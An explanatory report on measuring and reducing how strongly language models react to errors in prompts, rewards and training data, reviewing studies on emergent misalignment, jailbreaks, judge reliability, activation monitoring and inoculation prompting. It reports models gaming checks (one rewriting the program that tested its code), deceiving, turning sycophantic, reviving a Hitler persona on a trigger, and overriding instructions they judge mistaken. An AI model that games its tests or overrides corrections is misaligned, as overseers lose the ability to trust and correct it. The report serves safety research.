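Researchers' results are hard to compare because they have used different measures. They have measured the size of an error in typos, reward points or faulty examples, and the response by accuracy, refusals or harmful answers. Many also tested only one error size, and a single before-and-after comparison can't show whether behaviour changes in proportion to the error or jumps once the error passes a threshold. To find out, a developer needs a scale for the error, a scale for the behaviour, and measurements at enough error sizes to see how the behaviour varies with the error.

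### Sensitivity as a ratio

Suppose the airline sorts its assistant's replies into kinds, such as wrong baggage answers and insults. Let *r*(*k*, *d*) be the share of replies of kind *k* when the error has size *d*, and let *h*(*k*) be a weight for how harmful that kind is. Sensitivity is the harm-weighted change in behaviour divided by the size of the error:

S(*d*) = Σ *h*(*k*) × |*r*(*k*, *d*) − *r*(*k*, 0)| / *d*

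The sum covers every kind of reply. This formula was made for this question and is not an established measure. It uses published ways to measure the error and the change in behaviour, but the ratio and the harm weights are this report's additions.

Suppose the airline counts only wrong baggage answers, with a weight of 1. If their share rises from 2% to 5% when 1% of the training examples are wrong, and to 14% when 4% are wrong, S is 3 in both cases and the response is proportionate. If the share instead reached 40% when 4% were wrong, S would rise from 3 to 9.5. In a damped response, S falls as the error grows. A proportionate response also stays within the domain of the error, so the airline should calculate S separately for conversations about other subjects, where it should be close to zero.

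Without the absolute values, gains and losses would cancel, as happened when Tran's word swaps broke some answers and fixed others. But chance differences also count, so S will be above zero even for an error that has no effect. Comparing two runs with correct data gives a baseline, and only a value of S above it is evidence of a response.

### The size of the error

If a rewording keeps the meaning of an instruction, the AI's behaviour should not change, however many characters differ. Performance spread, the gap in performance between the best and worst wording, therefore doesn't need to be divided by the size of the rewording. When the meaning does change, someone has to judge how much it changed.

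Rewards have better scales. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020) proposes a distance called EPIC, which compares two rewards directly, without training a policy on either. It first removes differences that can't affect the best policy, such as a bonus point for obtaining a booking number that the reward takes back when the conversation ends. It then calculates the correlation ρ between the two rewards over a chosen sample of situations:

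distance = √((1 − ρ)/2)

The distance is 0 for equivalent rewards and 1 for opposite ones. If a grader is changed only by adding five points to every reply's score, its distance from the original grader is 0, as it should be. In the paper's experiments, the distance between a learned reward and the true one predicted how well policies trained on the learned reward would do, even in new environments.

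EPIC ignores how actions lead from one situation to the next. *STARC* (2023) proposes a family of distances that account for this, and reports that they can track worst-case regret much more closely. The difference matters less for an assistant that gets a single score for each reply.

A small EPIC distance between two reward functions doesn't guarantee a small effect on behaviour. Suppose a reward is a weighted sum of correctness and customer rating, which vary independently and by the same amount. Entering weights of 0.6 and 0.4 instead of 0.7 and 0.3 gives a distance of about 0.09. Now suppose the weights are right and scores have a standard deviation of 0.2, but a bug adds 2 points to any reply that falsely promises a refund, which one in 100,000 sampled replies does. The distance is only about 0.016, yet a policy that fully optimises this reward will make the false promise every time.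 The sample has to include the kinds of reply that training might produce, which a developer can't fully know in advance.

A study of faulty training data should report both the number of faulty examples and their share, because both matter. It should also check that those examples are faulty. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi review, researchers used a model's supposedly wrong answers as bad labels, but 16.4% of them were right, so the nominal error rate of 100% was really about 84%. Data with no added errors may still contain many errors. In an audit of 226,000 answers that automatic graders had rejected, 38.5% were correct.

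### The change in behaviour

In principle, the change in behaviour is a distance between two probability distributions over replies. There are far too many possible replies to list, so researchers usually count kinds of reply instead. The benchmark by Domingues and colleagues does this for eight behaviours, including deception, sycophancy and discrimination, and divides each rise by the largest rise possible:

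Δ = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

This makes behaviours with different starting rates comparable, but it can make a modest change look large. Gemma-4-31B already gave deceptive answers about 70% of the time before fine-tuning, so an average rise of 12.3 percentage points counted as 0.425.

Measuring several behaviours separately reveals changes that a single misalignment rate misses. Domingues and colleagues compared 1,317 pairs of fine-tuned models that had identical misalignment rates on the eight questions from the first emergent misalignment experiment. In 68% of the pairs, at least one behaviour differed by more than 0.20. For a typical pair, the largest difference was 0.28, four times the 0.07 they found when testing the same model on different random samples of questions. The single rate did track the overall amount of change well, with a rank correlation of 0.84,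 so it is a reasonable measure of how much a model changed but a poor guide to which behaviours changed.

The overall score weights all eight behaviours equally, which amounts to judging that equal increases in each are equally harmful. Averaged over models and datasets, deception rose by 0.429, while help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons rose by 0.042. Anyone who considers weapons help more than about ten times as bad as deception would judge the smaller increase to be worse. Experiments can't settle the weights, but a developer can choose them before seeing the results and publish the unweighted figures too.

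### Designing the experiment

Suppose the airline wants to know how wrong baggage answers in the training data affect its assistant. It could take 10,000 training examples and make 0, 30, 100, 300 or 1,000 of them wrong. Testing each dose with three random seeds would take 15 training runs.

The zero dose should contain the same baggage questions with correct answers of similar length. If the airline left those questions out, it couldn't separate the effect of the mistakes from the effect of training on baggage. Length matters because a difference in length explained most of the apparent recovery from bad advice in Rao and colleagues' experiment. A second series with a larger training set would show whether the result depends on the number of wrong answers or on their share of the set.

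The tests should include questions about baggage, questions about unrelated subjects, and some about unrelated subjects that also mention a bag. The third group is there because Dubiński and colleagues' poisoned-fish model misbehaved when a question mentioned a fishing trip, but not on the general questions.

Repeating runs with different random seeds shows how large a difference has to be to distinguish it from chance. If runs that differ only in their seed have a standard deviation of 2 points, the difference between two averages of three runs has a standard error of about 1.6 points, so a change of 3 points could easily be chance.

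A fitted curve uses all 15 runs together. One common choice in pharmacology is the Hill equation:

response = *M* × *d*ⁿ / (*m*ⁿ + *d*ⁿ)

*M* is the largest response, *m* is the dose that produces half of it, and *n* sets the steepness. When *n* is 1, raising the response from 10% to 90% of its maximum takes 81 times the dose. When *n* is 10, it takes a dose only about 55% larger, which in practice is a threshold. Estimating all three values requires more than three doses, with some of them on the steep part of the curve. If a straight line fits just as well, the data are not evidence of a threshold.

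Published studies tend to have only some of these features. Domingues and colleagues measured the numerator of S carefully, using matched controls and leaving out test questions on the subject of the training data. But they trained each combination of model and dataset with one seed, and they didn't vary the share of faulty examples, which left the denominator fixed.

### What one slope conceals

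The flipped-reward experiment by Lv and colleagues shows that a single ratio can be misleading. Flipping the rewards for 40% of questions lowered Qwen2.5-7B's peak accuracy on MATH-500 from 75.85% to 72.02%. This is a drop of 3.83 points, or about 0.1 point for each percentage point of questions with flipped rewards.

This slope isn't a general rule. Llama-3.1-8B's training collapsed at 30% noise, where the slope implies an accuracy loss of about 3 points. The slope doesn't even hold for Qwen, whose training failed at 50% noise. If Qwen's accuracy in that run stayed near its starting level of about 5%, each percentage point of noise between 40% and 50% lowered accuracy by about 6.7 points, 70 times the average up to 40%.

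The figure of 3.83 is imprecise too. If a model answers each of 500 questions once, a score near 75% has a standard error of about 2 points, not counting variation between seeds. On the other two tests Lv and colleagues used, the peak score was higher with 20% noise than with none, which they attributed to large fluctuations on difficult questions.

In another experiment, Lv and colleagues used real reward models, which judged the helpfulness of open-ended answers with 85%, 75% or 65% accuracy. GPT-4o then compared answers from the resulting language models on 200 questions. The language model trained at 85% accuracy won 4 percentage points more comparisons than it lost against the one trained at 75%, and 25 points more against the one trained at 65%. With 200 questions, the margin of error can be as large as 14 points, so although performance appears to fall faster as accuracy drops, the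 first gap could be zero or as large as it would be if performance fell in a straight line. The less accurate reward models also gave less varied scores, which can slow learning by itself, and Lv and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't separate this effect from the effect of lower accuracy.

### Jumps that a cut-off creates

An answer usually counts as misaligned if a judge scores it below 30 out of 100. This cut-off can make a gradual decline in scores look sudden, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the same problem for cut-offs in general. How sharp the jump looks depends on how much the scores vary. In the table, the average score falls in equal steps as the error grows, and individual scores follow a bell curve around that average.

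| Average score | Share below 30 if the standard deviation is 5 | Share below 30 if it is 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0.0% | 6.7% |
| 50 | 0.0% | 15.9% |
| 40 | 2.3% | 30.9% |
| 30 | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 20 | 97.7% | 69.1% |

The middle column looks like a threshold and the last column looks like a gradual rise, although the average fell by the same amount in both.

Researchers have debated this effect in work on emergent abilities, which seem absent in small models and appear suddenly in large ones. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that the suddenness comes from the researcher's choice of measure rather than a fundamental change in the model. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tested this on two sets of multiple-choice questions by measuring the probability the model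 gave to the correct answer instead of marking answers right or wrong. The jump still appeared once the model's error in predicting its training text had fallen below a certain level.

A later study by Sun and Wang found no sharp transition on any of twelve benchmarks, according to the survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025). They analysed 1,186 models on six of the benchmarks and 4,569 on six harder ones. But pooling thousands of models could hide jumps that happen at a different size in each model family, just as the smooth average in Dubiński and colleagues' results hid abrupt changes on single questions.

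These findings concern growing ability rather than growing error, but the same remedy applies. A study should plot the average score as well as the share past the cut-off, and try several cut-offs. Domingues and colleagues tried 15 combinations of cut-offs for misalignment and coherence. The ranking of their eight models hardly changed. Excluding the nearly unaffected Qwen3.8, the standard deviation of each model's overall score across the combinations was 3% to 12% of its mean.

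### Judges and lost ability

A judge that makes random mistakes shrinks every measured change by the same factor J that describes faulty graders. If J is 0.5, a true rise of 10 points appears as 5. The developer therefore underestimates the sensitivity, but can still recognise a threshold because the curve keeps its shape. The shape becomes unreliable when the judge's mistakes depend on something that changes with the dose, such as the length or tone of the answers.

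Using several judges helps less than one might expect. Domingues and colleagues used two AI judges from different companies and measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.80 between the two judges but only about 0.6 between the judges and a human annotator, so the judges probably shared some mistakes. An analysis cited by Gupta and Joshi found that nine leading models used as judges were equivalent to about two independent judges.

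The judges agreed with the human even less on deception, at 0.44 and 0.36. Deception also accounted for 63% of the cases in which two models with the same single rate differed most. The evidence that such models behave differently therefore relies on one of the behaviours that the judges score least reliably, though the human labels covered only about 22 answers per behaviour.

Fine-tuning can also make a model less capable, and a model that has forgotten a fact may appear to be lying. Domingues and colleagues flag a result when average performance on three ordinary tests falls by more than 5 percentage points while misalignment rises. Lost ability seems to explain little of their overall result. Across models and datasets, it correlated only weakly with the behaviours it could most easily be mistaken for, and the matched controls stayed near zero on average.

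One result shows why controls are necessary. Ministral-3-14B scored 0.275 on the misalignment scale after training on secure code, while no other control scored above 0.09. For that model, training on code of any kind may explain part of the apparent effect of insecure code.

### Small samples and signals inside the model

In *Trait-Space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026), Nghiem, Ho and colleagues tested models every ten training steps with 72 questions, taking one answer to each. One misaligned answer gives a rate of 1.4%, which they treat as the noise floor. They call a model dangerous when the rate exceeds 6%, which requires at least five misaligned answers.

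That rule rarely raises a false alarm, since a model with a true rate of 1.4% would give five or more bad answers in only about one test in 300. But a model with a true rate of 8%, roughly where Nghiem and colleagues consider misbehaviour noticeable, would pass about 31% of the time, so some doses on a dose-response curve would look safe by chance.

They mainly wanted to replace most of this testing with a signal from inside the model that takes fewer resources to measure. They found seven directions in the model's internal activity that correspond to traits such as honesty and power-seeking, then recorded how far training moved the model along each one. A predictor fitted to earlier runs used these seven numbers to estimate the misalignment rate. On new training data, it missed 4 of 217 dangerous checkpoints and raised 5 false alarms on 251 safe ones. Monitoring training loss, as developers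 usually do, missed 47% of the dangerous checkpoints.

The amount of internal change is not a good measure of the response. When Nghiem and colleagues trained models on good and bad answers to the same questions about extreme sports, the good answers moved the Llama model 72% as far internally as the bad ones did. Yet no model trained on good answers had a misalignment rate above 0.5%, and the models trained on bad answers had rates of 7% to 26%. The pattern of change across the seven traits separated the two cases better than the distance did.

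The monitor also rarely gives early warning. In 24 runs that became dangerous, the alarm came before the misbehaviour in four, at the same checkpoint in 16 and later in four. The monitor needs recalibrating for new models too. The main version missed every dangerous checkpoint when applied unchanged to a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, and refitting it on that model's own runs cut the misses to 16%.

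Very rare behaviours escape even large tests. To have a 95% chance of seeing something that happens once in 10,000 replies, a developer needs about 30,000 replies. Domingues and colleagues collected roughly 4,000 per behaviour, which would reveal it about a third of the time. Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* describes a way to find such behaviours with fewer samples. The method takes the scores that the model gives each possible next token before and after training, and exaggerates the difference:

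amplified score = score after + α × (score after − score before)

When α is 0.3, a token that training made twice as probable gets a further boost of about 23%. These boosts multiply from token to token, so a small shift can become a large one over a whole reply.

Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models, fine-tuned a one-billion-parameter Llama model on medical advice, 5% of which was bad. The model gave a harmful answer about once in 10,000 replies when asked what to do about a tiresome husband. Amplification raised this rate to one in 30. A normal test would have shown almost no effect from the 5% of bad advice, although training had already changed the model. Some of the answers that the judge marked as harmful were mild, such as a suggestion to build a friendship with the husband before leaving, so the rate of seriously harmful answers was probably lower.

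The amplified rate can't serve as the numerator of S, because it depends on the chosen α. In another test, Goodfire followed a model through reinforcement learning and asked it for a hurtful message. After 5% of the training, the model refused in all 50,000 ordinary samples, while the amplified version, with α at 20, complied once in 25. By the end of training, the model complied once in 100 without amplification, a quarter of the earlier amplified rate. A developer can use amplification to find which behaviours to look for, but has to use ordinary samples at each dose to measure how common they are.

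## Training methods that keep responses proportionate

When tests show that small errors change an assistant's behaviour too much, its developer can try to train it to be less sensitive to them. The available methods act on prompts, rewards or fine-tuning data, and each covers only some kinds of error. They can also overcorrect, making the assistant ignore changes that should affect it.

### The same answer to a reworded question

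The simplest way to make a model less sensitive to wording is to vary the wording of its training examples. In *Prompt-Robust Language Models*, Sadrieh and Štefánik (2026) fine-tuned four models with up to 8 billion parameters on 48 datasets, using several prompt templates for each dataset. They tested the models on 11 datasets from new tasks, scoring the overlap between each answer and the correct one from 0 to 1. For Llama-3.2-1B, varied templates raised the score under the worst template from 0.210 to 0.363.

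The order of the examples also mattered. Training updates the parameters after each batch of examples, and gains were most reliable when each batch used a single template. When a batch contained every template for the same example, the templates pushed 57–64% of the parameters in conflicting directions. The gap between the best and worst templates was still 40–57% of performance under every method, and several methods lowered the worst score on the 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

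Consistency training explicitly trains a model to respond the same way to two versions of a prompt. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) start with a "clean" question and record the model's answer. They then add something that should make no difference, such as the user's wrong guess, and fine-tune the model to give its clean answer to the altered question. The airline could ask its assistant whether a 25 kg suitcase is within the limit, then train it to give the same answer to passengers who insist that it is. The model supplies the training answers itself, so nobody has to write new ones. A second version of the method trains the model's internal activity, rather than its words, to match across the two prompts.

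Irpan and colleagues also used the method against jailbreaks, which disguise a harmful request so that the model doesn't refuse it. On one test, matching the words cut the success rate of jailbreaks against Gemini 2.5 Flash from 67.8% to 2.9%. But the model also refused more harmless requests that looked dangerous. It answered 75.5% of these, compared with 88.3% after training that matched internal activity. Matching internal activity let through more jailbreaks, though, with an average of 38.1% succeeding over two tests, compared with 5.7% for matching the words.

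Irpan and colleagues acknowledge that a model might learn to ignore too much. An assistant that gives the same refund answer whatever a passenger believes might also stop noticing when a passenger mentions a flexible ticket. They found no loss of general knowledge in their tests, but they did not thoroughly test attention to detail.

Consistency training also assumes that the clean answer is good. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) fine-tuned models to have one of several faults, then applied consistency training. The table shows the average change in how often the fault appeared, in percentage points.

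| Fault | Matching words | Matching internal activity |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | −48.5 | −55.2 |
| Emergent misalignment | −17.5 | −17.2 |
| Sycophancy | +10.0 | +18.8 |

Africa and Mani suggest that sycophancy survives consistency training because sycophantic answers follow much the same pattern of praise and agreement across tasks, while reward hacks vary from task to task. Consistency training is less likely to reinforce bad behaviour if the model behaves well to begin with. In a comparison of Llama models, it raised sycophancy by 19.8 points in models without prior instruction training but barely changed it in models that had such training. Irpan and colleagues avoided the problem in their jailbreak training by using only prompts that the model already refused when the jailbreak was absent.

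### Penalties and pessimism

The usual protection against errors in rewards is the KL penalty. The software divides a reply's current probability by its probability under the starting model, then subtracts λ times the natural logarithm of the result from the reward. A reply that has become ten times as probable therefore loses 2.3λ.

The penalty makes rare bad replies harder to exploit, but it protects less well against bad replies that are already common. Suppose λ is 0.5 and a faulty grader gives one kind of bad reply one point more than every other kind of reply. If the starting model wrote that bad reply 10% of the time, its share rises to 45%.

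The penalty makes random errors more harmful. Suppose the assistant gets 20% of refunds right before training. With λ at 0.5, a perfect grader can raise this to 65%, but a grader with a J of 0.5 only to 40%. A developer therefore can't choose λ without knowing which kind of error the grader makes.

In fine-tuning, the same kind of penalty kept bad advice from causing broad misalignment in *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard*.

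Pessimism means trusting a high score only if several reward models agree on it. The developer trains the reward models separately and gives each reply the lowest of their scores, or their average minus a penalty for disagreement. Suppose all five reward models give an ordinary good reply 1, and four correctly give a false refund promise 0, but the fifth mistakenly gives it 6. The promise's average score is 1.2, which would rank it above the good reply, but using its lowest score, 0, ranks it below.

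Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) tested pessimistic scoring with an ensemble of reward models in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, using a larger reward model in place of human judgement. Even with a quarter of the preference labels wrong, pessimistic scoring almost eliminated overoptimisation when the software generated many replies and kept the one with the highest score. In reinforcement learning, pessimistic scoring reduced overoptimisation, and adding a small KL penalty prevented it.

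Pessimism requires several reward models, and it fails when they all make the same mistake. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein et al., 2023) found that some reward hacking remained for this reason. If customers give flattering replies high ratings, every reward model trained on those ratings is likely to overrate flattery.

Following the most pessimistic grader is also a poor remedy for random errors. Suppose three graders each independently accept 10% of wrong answers and reject 10% of right ones. Each grader's J, the share of right answers accepted minus the share of wrong answers accepted, is 0.8. A majority vote raises J to 0.94. Requiring all three to accept an answer lowers it to 0.73, because 27% of right answers get at least one rejection.

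### Correcting the grader

A developer who knows how often a grader makes random mistakes can correct for them without finding the individual mistakes:

corrected score = (score − false-positive rate) / J

If the grader accepts 20% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones, J (1 minus both error rates) is 0.7. With the correction, an accepted answer scores 1.14 and a rejected one −0.29. Right answers then average 1 and wrong ones average 0, as they would with a perfect grader. The correction adds noise when J is small. At a J of 0.1, accepted and rejected answers are 10 points apart, so each grading mistake has a large effect. GRPO would cancel the correction by rescaling each group's scores, so developers have to apply the correction after that step.

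Gupta and Joshi describe a version of the correction that needs only the false-negative rate, which is how often the grader rejects right answers. It estimates this rate by sending about 10% of rejected answers to a second, small grader. When the main grader rejected right answers in certain formats, the correction raised the score after training from 20.4 to 31.2. With ordinary graders, the gains were only 1.2 to 2.8 points. The method failed when wrong entries in the answer key matched the model's own typical mistakes, because those errors were not random.

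Neither correction has been tested on false positives that a model can exploit, and assuming a fixed error rate would be wrong for them anyway, because the rate rises as the model learns what triggers them. The developer has to repair the grader instead. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi review, researchers searched for phrases that fooled a language model acting as the grader, then trained the grader to reject them. The average number of false positives during training fell from 655 to 42, and none of the eight collapses seen with the original grader recurred. But a new search found other phrases that fooled the repaired grader 9% to 31% of the time.

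An easier change is to tell the model how good the feedback is. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) adds a label for the type of evaluation to each training prompt, so that a model can learn from weak feedback how to behave under stricter evaluation. Its two experiments were deliberately small, so they don't establish whether the method would work in ordinary training.

### Inoculation prompting

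Sometimes most of the available training examples are useful in one way and harmful in another. Suppose most of the airline's old customer-service replies are accurate but rude. If the airline deletes those, it has little left to train on.

Inoculation prompting is meant to let a model learn from flawed examples without adopting the flaw as a general habit. Suppose the training data contains customer service replies that are accurate but rude. The developer leaves the replies unchanged and adds an instruction that asks for the rudeness to the training prompts, such as "You are rude to customers." The developer then fine-tunes the model as usual and removes the instruction before release. If the method works, the assistant learns the facts in the replies but is rude only when someone asks it to be.

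In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) attribute this effect to the instruction making the examples less surprising. In supervised fine-tuning, the push to raise the score of the next token in an example equals 1 minus the token's current probability. If a rude opening has a probability of 1% without the instruction and 80% with it, the instruction cuts the push from 0.99 to 0.20. Because rudeness is already likely in that context, training does less to make the model ruder in general. In a discussion of *Inoculation prompting*, a researcher who worked on a second study of the method gives the related explanation that the prompt makes the model behave worse than the training data, so training does not strengthen a reward-hacking character.

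In a simple test, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on mathematics answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. When the training prompt said "You always speak in Spanish", the model answered new questions in English after training but still often used capitals. When the training prompt told it to use capitals instead, the model often answered in Spanish but without capitals.

The same method also reduces emergent misalignment. Tan and colleagues used the prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" with three datasets, including the insecure code, and misalignment fell sharply in all three. *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* reports that, across three models with 6.9 billion parameters, 6.6% to 7.3% of answers were misaligned without inoculation, compared with 0.2% to 0.3% with strong inoculation.

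Inoculation can also limit the damage from a faulty reward. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), two Qwen models had to solve arithmetic puzzles and could cheat by altering the test. They cheated almost every time with a training prompt that pointed to the loophole, but almost never without it. However, *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (Africa and Holmes, 2026) cites another study in which the method gave only partial protection against reward hacking. It also reports that Anthropic used inoculation in training Claude Opus 4.6 and as a backup measure for Claude Mythos Preview.

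The developer needs some idea of the fault in advance. Tan and colleagues found that a training prompt that mentioned writing code, but not the errors in it, did not prevent misalignment. *Alex Mallen's Shortform* notes that the best prompts for supervised fine-tuning described the exact way a model would cheat, while general ones worked well in Anthropic's reinforcement learning. Tan and colleagues' general prompt stopped the broad misalignment, but it fits this pattern better than that result suggests, because their models still wrote insecure code.

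Part of the effect comes from using a fixed prompt during training, whatever that prompt asks for. In *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, Riché and Warncke (2026) found that any fixed training prompt can make what the model learns depend on that prompt being present, including the behaviour the developer wants. Without the prompt, the airline's assistant might become polite again but forget the facts. Rewording the prompt from one example to the next sometimes restored the wanted behaviour, but often brought back the unwanted behaviour too.

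Inoculation does badly when the model has to replace a behaviour with a better one, not just stop it. To avoid sycophancy, for example, a model has to reject the user's false claim and give the right answer. According to *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy*, inoculation rarely produced such corrections.

### How the behaviour comes back

An inoculated model has usually still learned the unwanted behaviour, and the right prompt can bring it back. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the "malicious, evil assistant" prompt. The model seemed normal without a system prompt, but even the prompt "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI" made some of its answers misaligned. Misaligned answers were especially common with a prompt that closely followed two of the three lines xAI blamed for Grok's behaviour. Neither prompt had this effect on the original GPT-4.1.

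An inoculation prompt can bring out an unwanted behaviour more often than the original trigger would have without inoculation. Dubiński and colleagues also used the facts that match Hitler's biography, in a version where a formatting instruction brings out the persona. Without inoculation, the model called itself Hitler in 31% of replies to that instruction. They then trained ten models with the inoculation prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character." Seven of the ten called themselves Hitler in at most 1% of such replies. But restoring the training prompt raised the rate to nearly 100%, and the opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters", also brought the persona back in many cases. A different inoculation prompt brought it back much less often, so these results don't establish that the effect is typical.

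An inoculation prompt causes less misalignment on other questions when the model has trained on answers it wrote itself, as it does in reinforcement learning. In one test, GPT-4.1 was trained on deliberately wrong answers to trivia questions. With the inoculation prompt, 11.6% of its answers to other questions were misaligned if it had trained on its own wrong answers, and 21.6% if it had trained on another model's.

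Developers may be able to predict which prompts will bring the behaviour back after inoculation prompting. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that prompts did this more strongly when they put the model in an internal state closer to the one the inoculation prompt produced. Similarity between internal states was a better predictor than similarity between the texts.

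### Adding ordinary data

Diluting faulty data with ordinary examples, or training on ordinary examples afterwards, can hide misalignment without removing it. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 helpful conversations. Misaligned answers almost disappeared. They were about ten times as common when the prompt requested a Python string, though the rate was still only 0.41%.

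Ordinary data helps more when it shows the model where the unwanted behaviour doesn't belong. In *Don't Inoculate Everything*, Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026) gave varied, ordinary prompts to the 5% of examples that were free of the fault, repeated these examples until they made up a quarter of the training data, and inoculated the rest. Across six combinations of model and fault, the unwanted behaviour leaked less than with standard inoculation, and the models kept more of what they were supposed to learn.

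Repeating the small clean set worked about as well as having clean examples make up 25% or 50% of the data. Leakage rose substantially when faulty examples got into the clean set, but mistakenly inoculating a clean example made little difference. A developer who is unsure about an example should therefore inoculate it.

The model still misbehaves if a user types the inoculation prompt. To prevent this, Africa and Holmes replaced the English prompt with a new token. They first trained the token to represent the fault, using about a thousand pairs of good and bad answers. They then used it as the whole inoculation prompt and deleted it before release. Given the English prompt, a Qwen model trained on reckless sports advice gave misaligned answers 32% of the time after Dymkiewicz and colleagues' method and 0.1% of the time after Africa and Holmes's.

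Deleting the token blocks access to the behaviour but leaves it in the model. With access to the parameters, Africa and Holmes found prompts that restored the behaviour in two of three models, but not in Qwen. The method also failed on sycophancy and harassment, and one model lost some of the behaviour it was supposed to keep.

Consistency training may more directly prevent the misalignment that inoculated models show when given the inoculation prompt. In *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026) trained inoculated models to answer the same way with and without that prompt. Misalignment under the prompt fell to nearly zero in three models, and paraphrases of the prompt no longer worked well at triggering it either. However, each test had only 40 answers, and a model that misbehaved 5% of the time would show no misbehaviour in such a test about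 13% of the time.

### Steering during training

Developers can also change a model's internal activity during training. They first find a direction that represents an unwanted trait by subtracting the activity behind answers without the trait from the activity behind answers that show it. Preventative steering adds this direction during fine-tuning and removes it afterwards. As with inoculation, the reasoning is that if the model already leans towards the trait, training will do less to instil it. Concept ablation instead removes the direction during training, so the model can't use it to fit the data. *Steering RL Training* describes both as promising for supervised fine-tuning, but says that researchers know less about such methods in reinforcement learning.

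Gupta and Joshi review a reinforcement learning experiment that used a direction for taking shortcuts. A small model, Phi-4-mini, could rewrite the program that tested its code, and by the end of ordinary training it did so in 99.9% of attempts. When the experimenters lowered the advantage of attempts that scored high on the shortcut direction, cheating fell to 24.9%, and the share of problems the model solved rose from 1.2% to 12.0%. Suppressing the direction only while the model wrote its answers left the cheating rate at 72.3%.

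This method could help against an exploitable error in the grader even if the developer can't fix it. But it requires access to the model's internals and a direction that captures the right fault, and the experiment covered only one way of cheating.

### Reasons behind the rules

Most of these methods require the developer to know roughly what will go wrong. A model that understands what a rule is for might also handle mistakes that nobody anticipated.

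Anthropic's 2026 constitution for Claude explains most of its rules and relies more on judgement than on fixed instructions. One of its examples is a system prompt that asks for formal English, followed by a user who writes in French. The business may have cared only about formality and forgotten that some users don't speak English, or it may have wanted English specifically. If the prompt contains no further clue, the constitution suggests that Claude might reply formally in both English and French.

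OpenAI moved in a similar direction in October 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* describes a Model Spec built around five values, with faithfulness to human intent as the foundation. Instructions are normally the best evidence of that intent, but the model needs judgement in situations they don't cover. OpenAI dropped much of its detailed guidance on style and is exploring ways to teach models why its principles matter.

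There is some evidence that a model's background knowledge can change what it learns from later data. Tan and colleagues first taught a Qwen model to write in capitals when its prompt said "You are Alice." Only after this training did that line work as an inoculation prompt against capitals. In a more realistic case, models were trained on insecure code requested for a class, and the innocent reason seemed to prevent broad misalignment. But Dubiński and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time when questions came with a similar note about preparing a class. The reason had limited the damage, but the model had partly learned to misbehave when a prompt included that kind of note.

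Teaching a model facts about its situation may not be enough to prevent emergent misalignment. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) reports that fine-tuning a model on synthetic documents written to give it a particular belief did not protect it against emergent misalignment from reward hacking. None of these experiments compares a specification that explains its rules with one that only states the same rules, so the case for giving reasons rests more on argument than on measurement.

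### Repairing errors and accepting correction

A model that overrides apparent mistakes may also override real corrections. Suppose the airline stops offering refunds for a certain fare and adds an instruction saying so. An assistant that has learned to value generous service might decide that the instruction is a mistake and keep promising refunds. Its behaviour becomes harder to change as it gets better at finding reasons why an instruction can't be meant seriously.

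Even a model with good judgement would often be wrong when it suspects a mistake, because most odd instructions are deliberate. Suppose 100 of 10,000 unusual instructions are mistakes. A model that spots 90% of the mistakes and wrongly suspects 5% of the deliberate instructions will flag 90 mistakes and 495 deliberate instructions. If it silently overrides everything it flags, 85% of its overrides will go against the developer's wishes. If it instead asks, or follows the instruction and mentions its doubt, the false alarms do little harm.

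The problem is worse when training has damaged the model's values, because the model then uses those values to decide what counts as a mistake. A sycophantic assistant could treat an instruction to be blunt as an error. Anthropic's constitution supports human oversight partly because training is imperfect and a model may have bad values without knowing it. Under the constitution, Claude may disagree openly and decline a task, but it may not resist correction through deception or sabotage, and it should give this rule very high priority even if its own reasoning seems to justify an exception.

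The assistant still has to decide when an instruction is unclear enough to interpret freely, but stating its interpretation limits the effect of a wrong guess. If it says it is treating the refund line as a mistake, the airline can correct the assistant if that is wrong.

### Training for both halves of the problem

A proportionate model has to ignore changes that don't matter and respond to those that do. Most methods only train models to ignore changes that don't matter. Ismailov and Asanova call for training that rewards both, but they only tested existing models. More reasoning did not solve the problem in their tests. When they replaced ordinary words with obscure technical terms, the reasoning versions of the models were 4 percentage points more likely to return the solution to the original problem.

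Contrastive training comes closest to making a model both ignore rewording that keeps the meaning and respond to small changes that alter it. According to *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026), language models tend to group prompts internally by wording rather than meaning. A contrastive method called CoIN trains a model to form similar internal states for prompts that mean the same thing, and different ones for prompts that look alike but differ in meaning.

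Sadrieh and Štefánik found that CoIN separated meanings well only under the conditions used in training. When each prompt came with its answer, CoIN scored at least 0.74 on separating meanings, while every other method scored at most 0.063. When the prompt came alone, as it does in use, CoIN's advantage shrank to at most 0.03 in the Qwen models and disappeared in the Llama models. In most cases, CoIN also did no better than varying the templates.

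Even a successful version would teach a model whether two prompts differ in meaning, but not by how much. To learn proportionate responses, a model would need examples in which dropping "current" from the airline's weather rule changes a few replies and dropping "not" reverses the rule. It would also need similar examples for rewards and training data, where doubling the error should roughly double the change in behaviour. None of the methods described here trains a model to grade its responses in this way.
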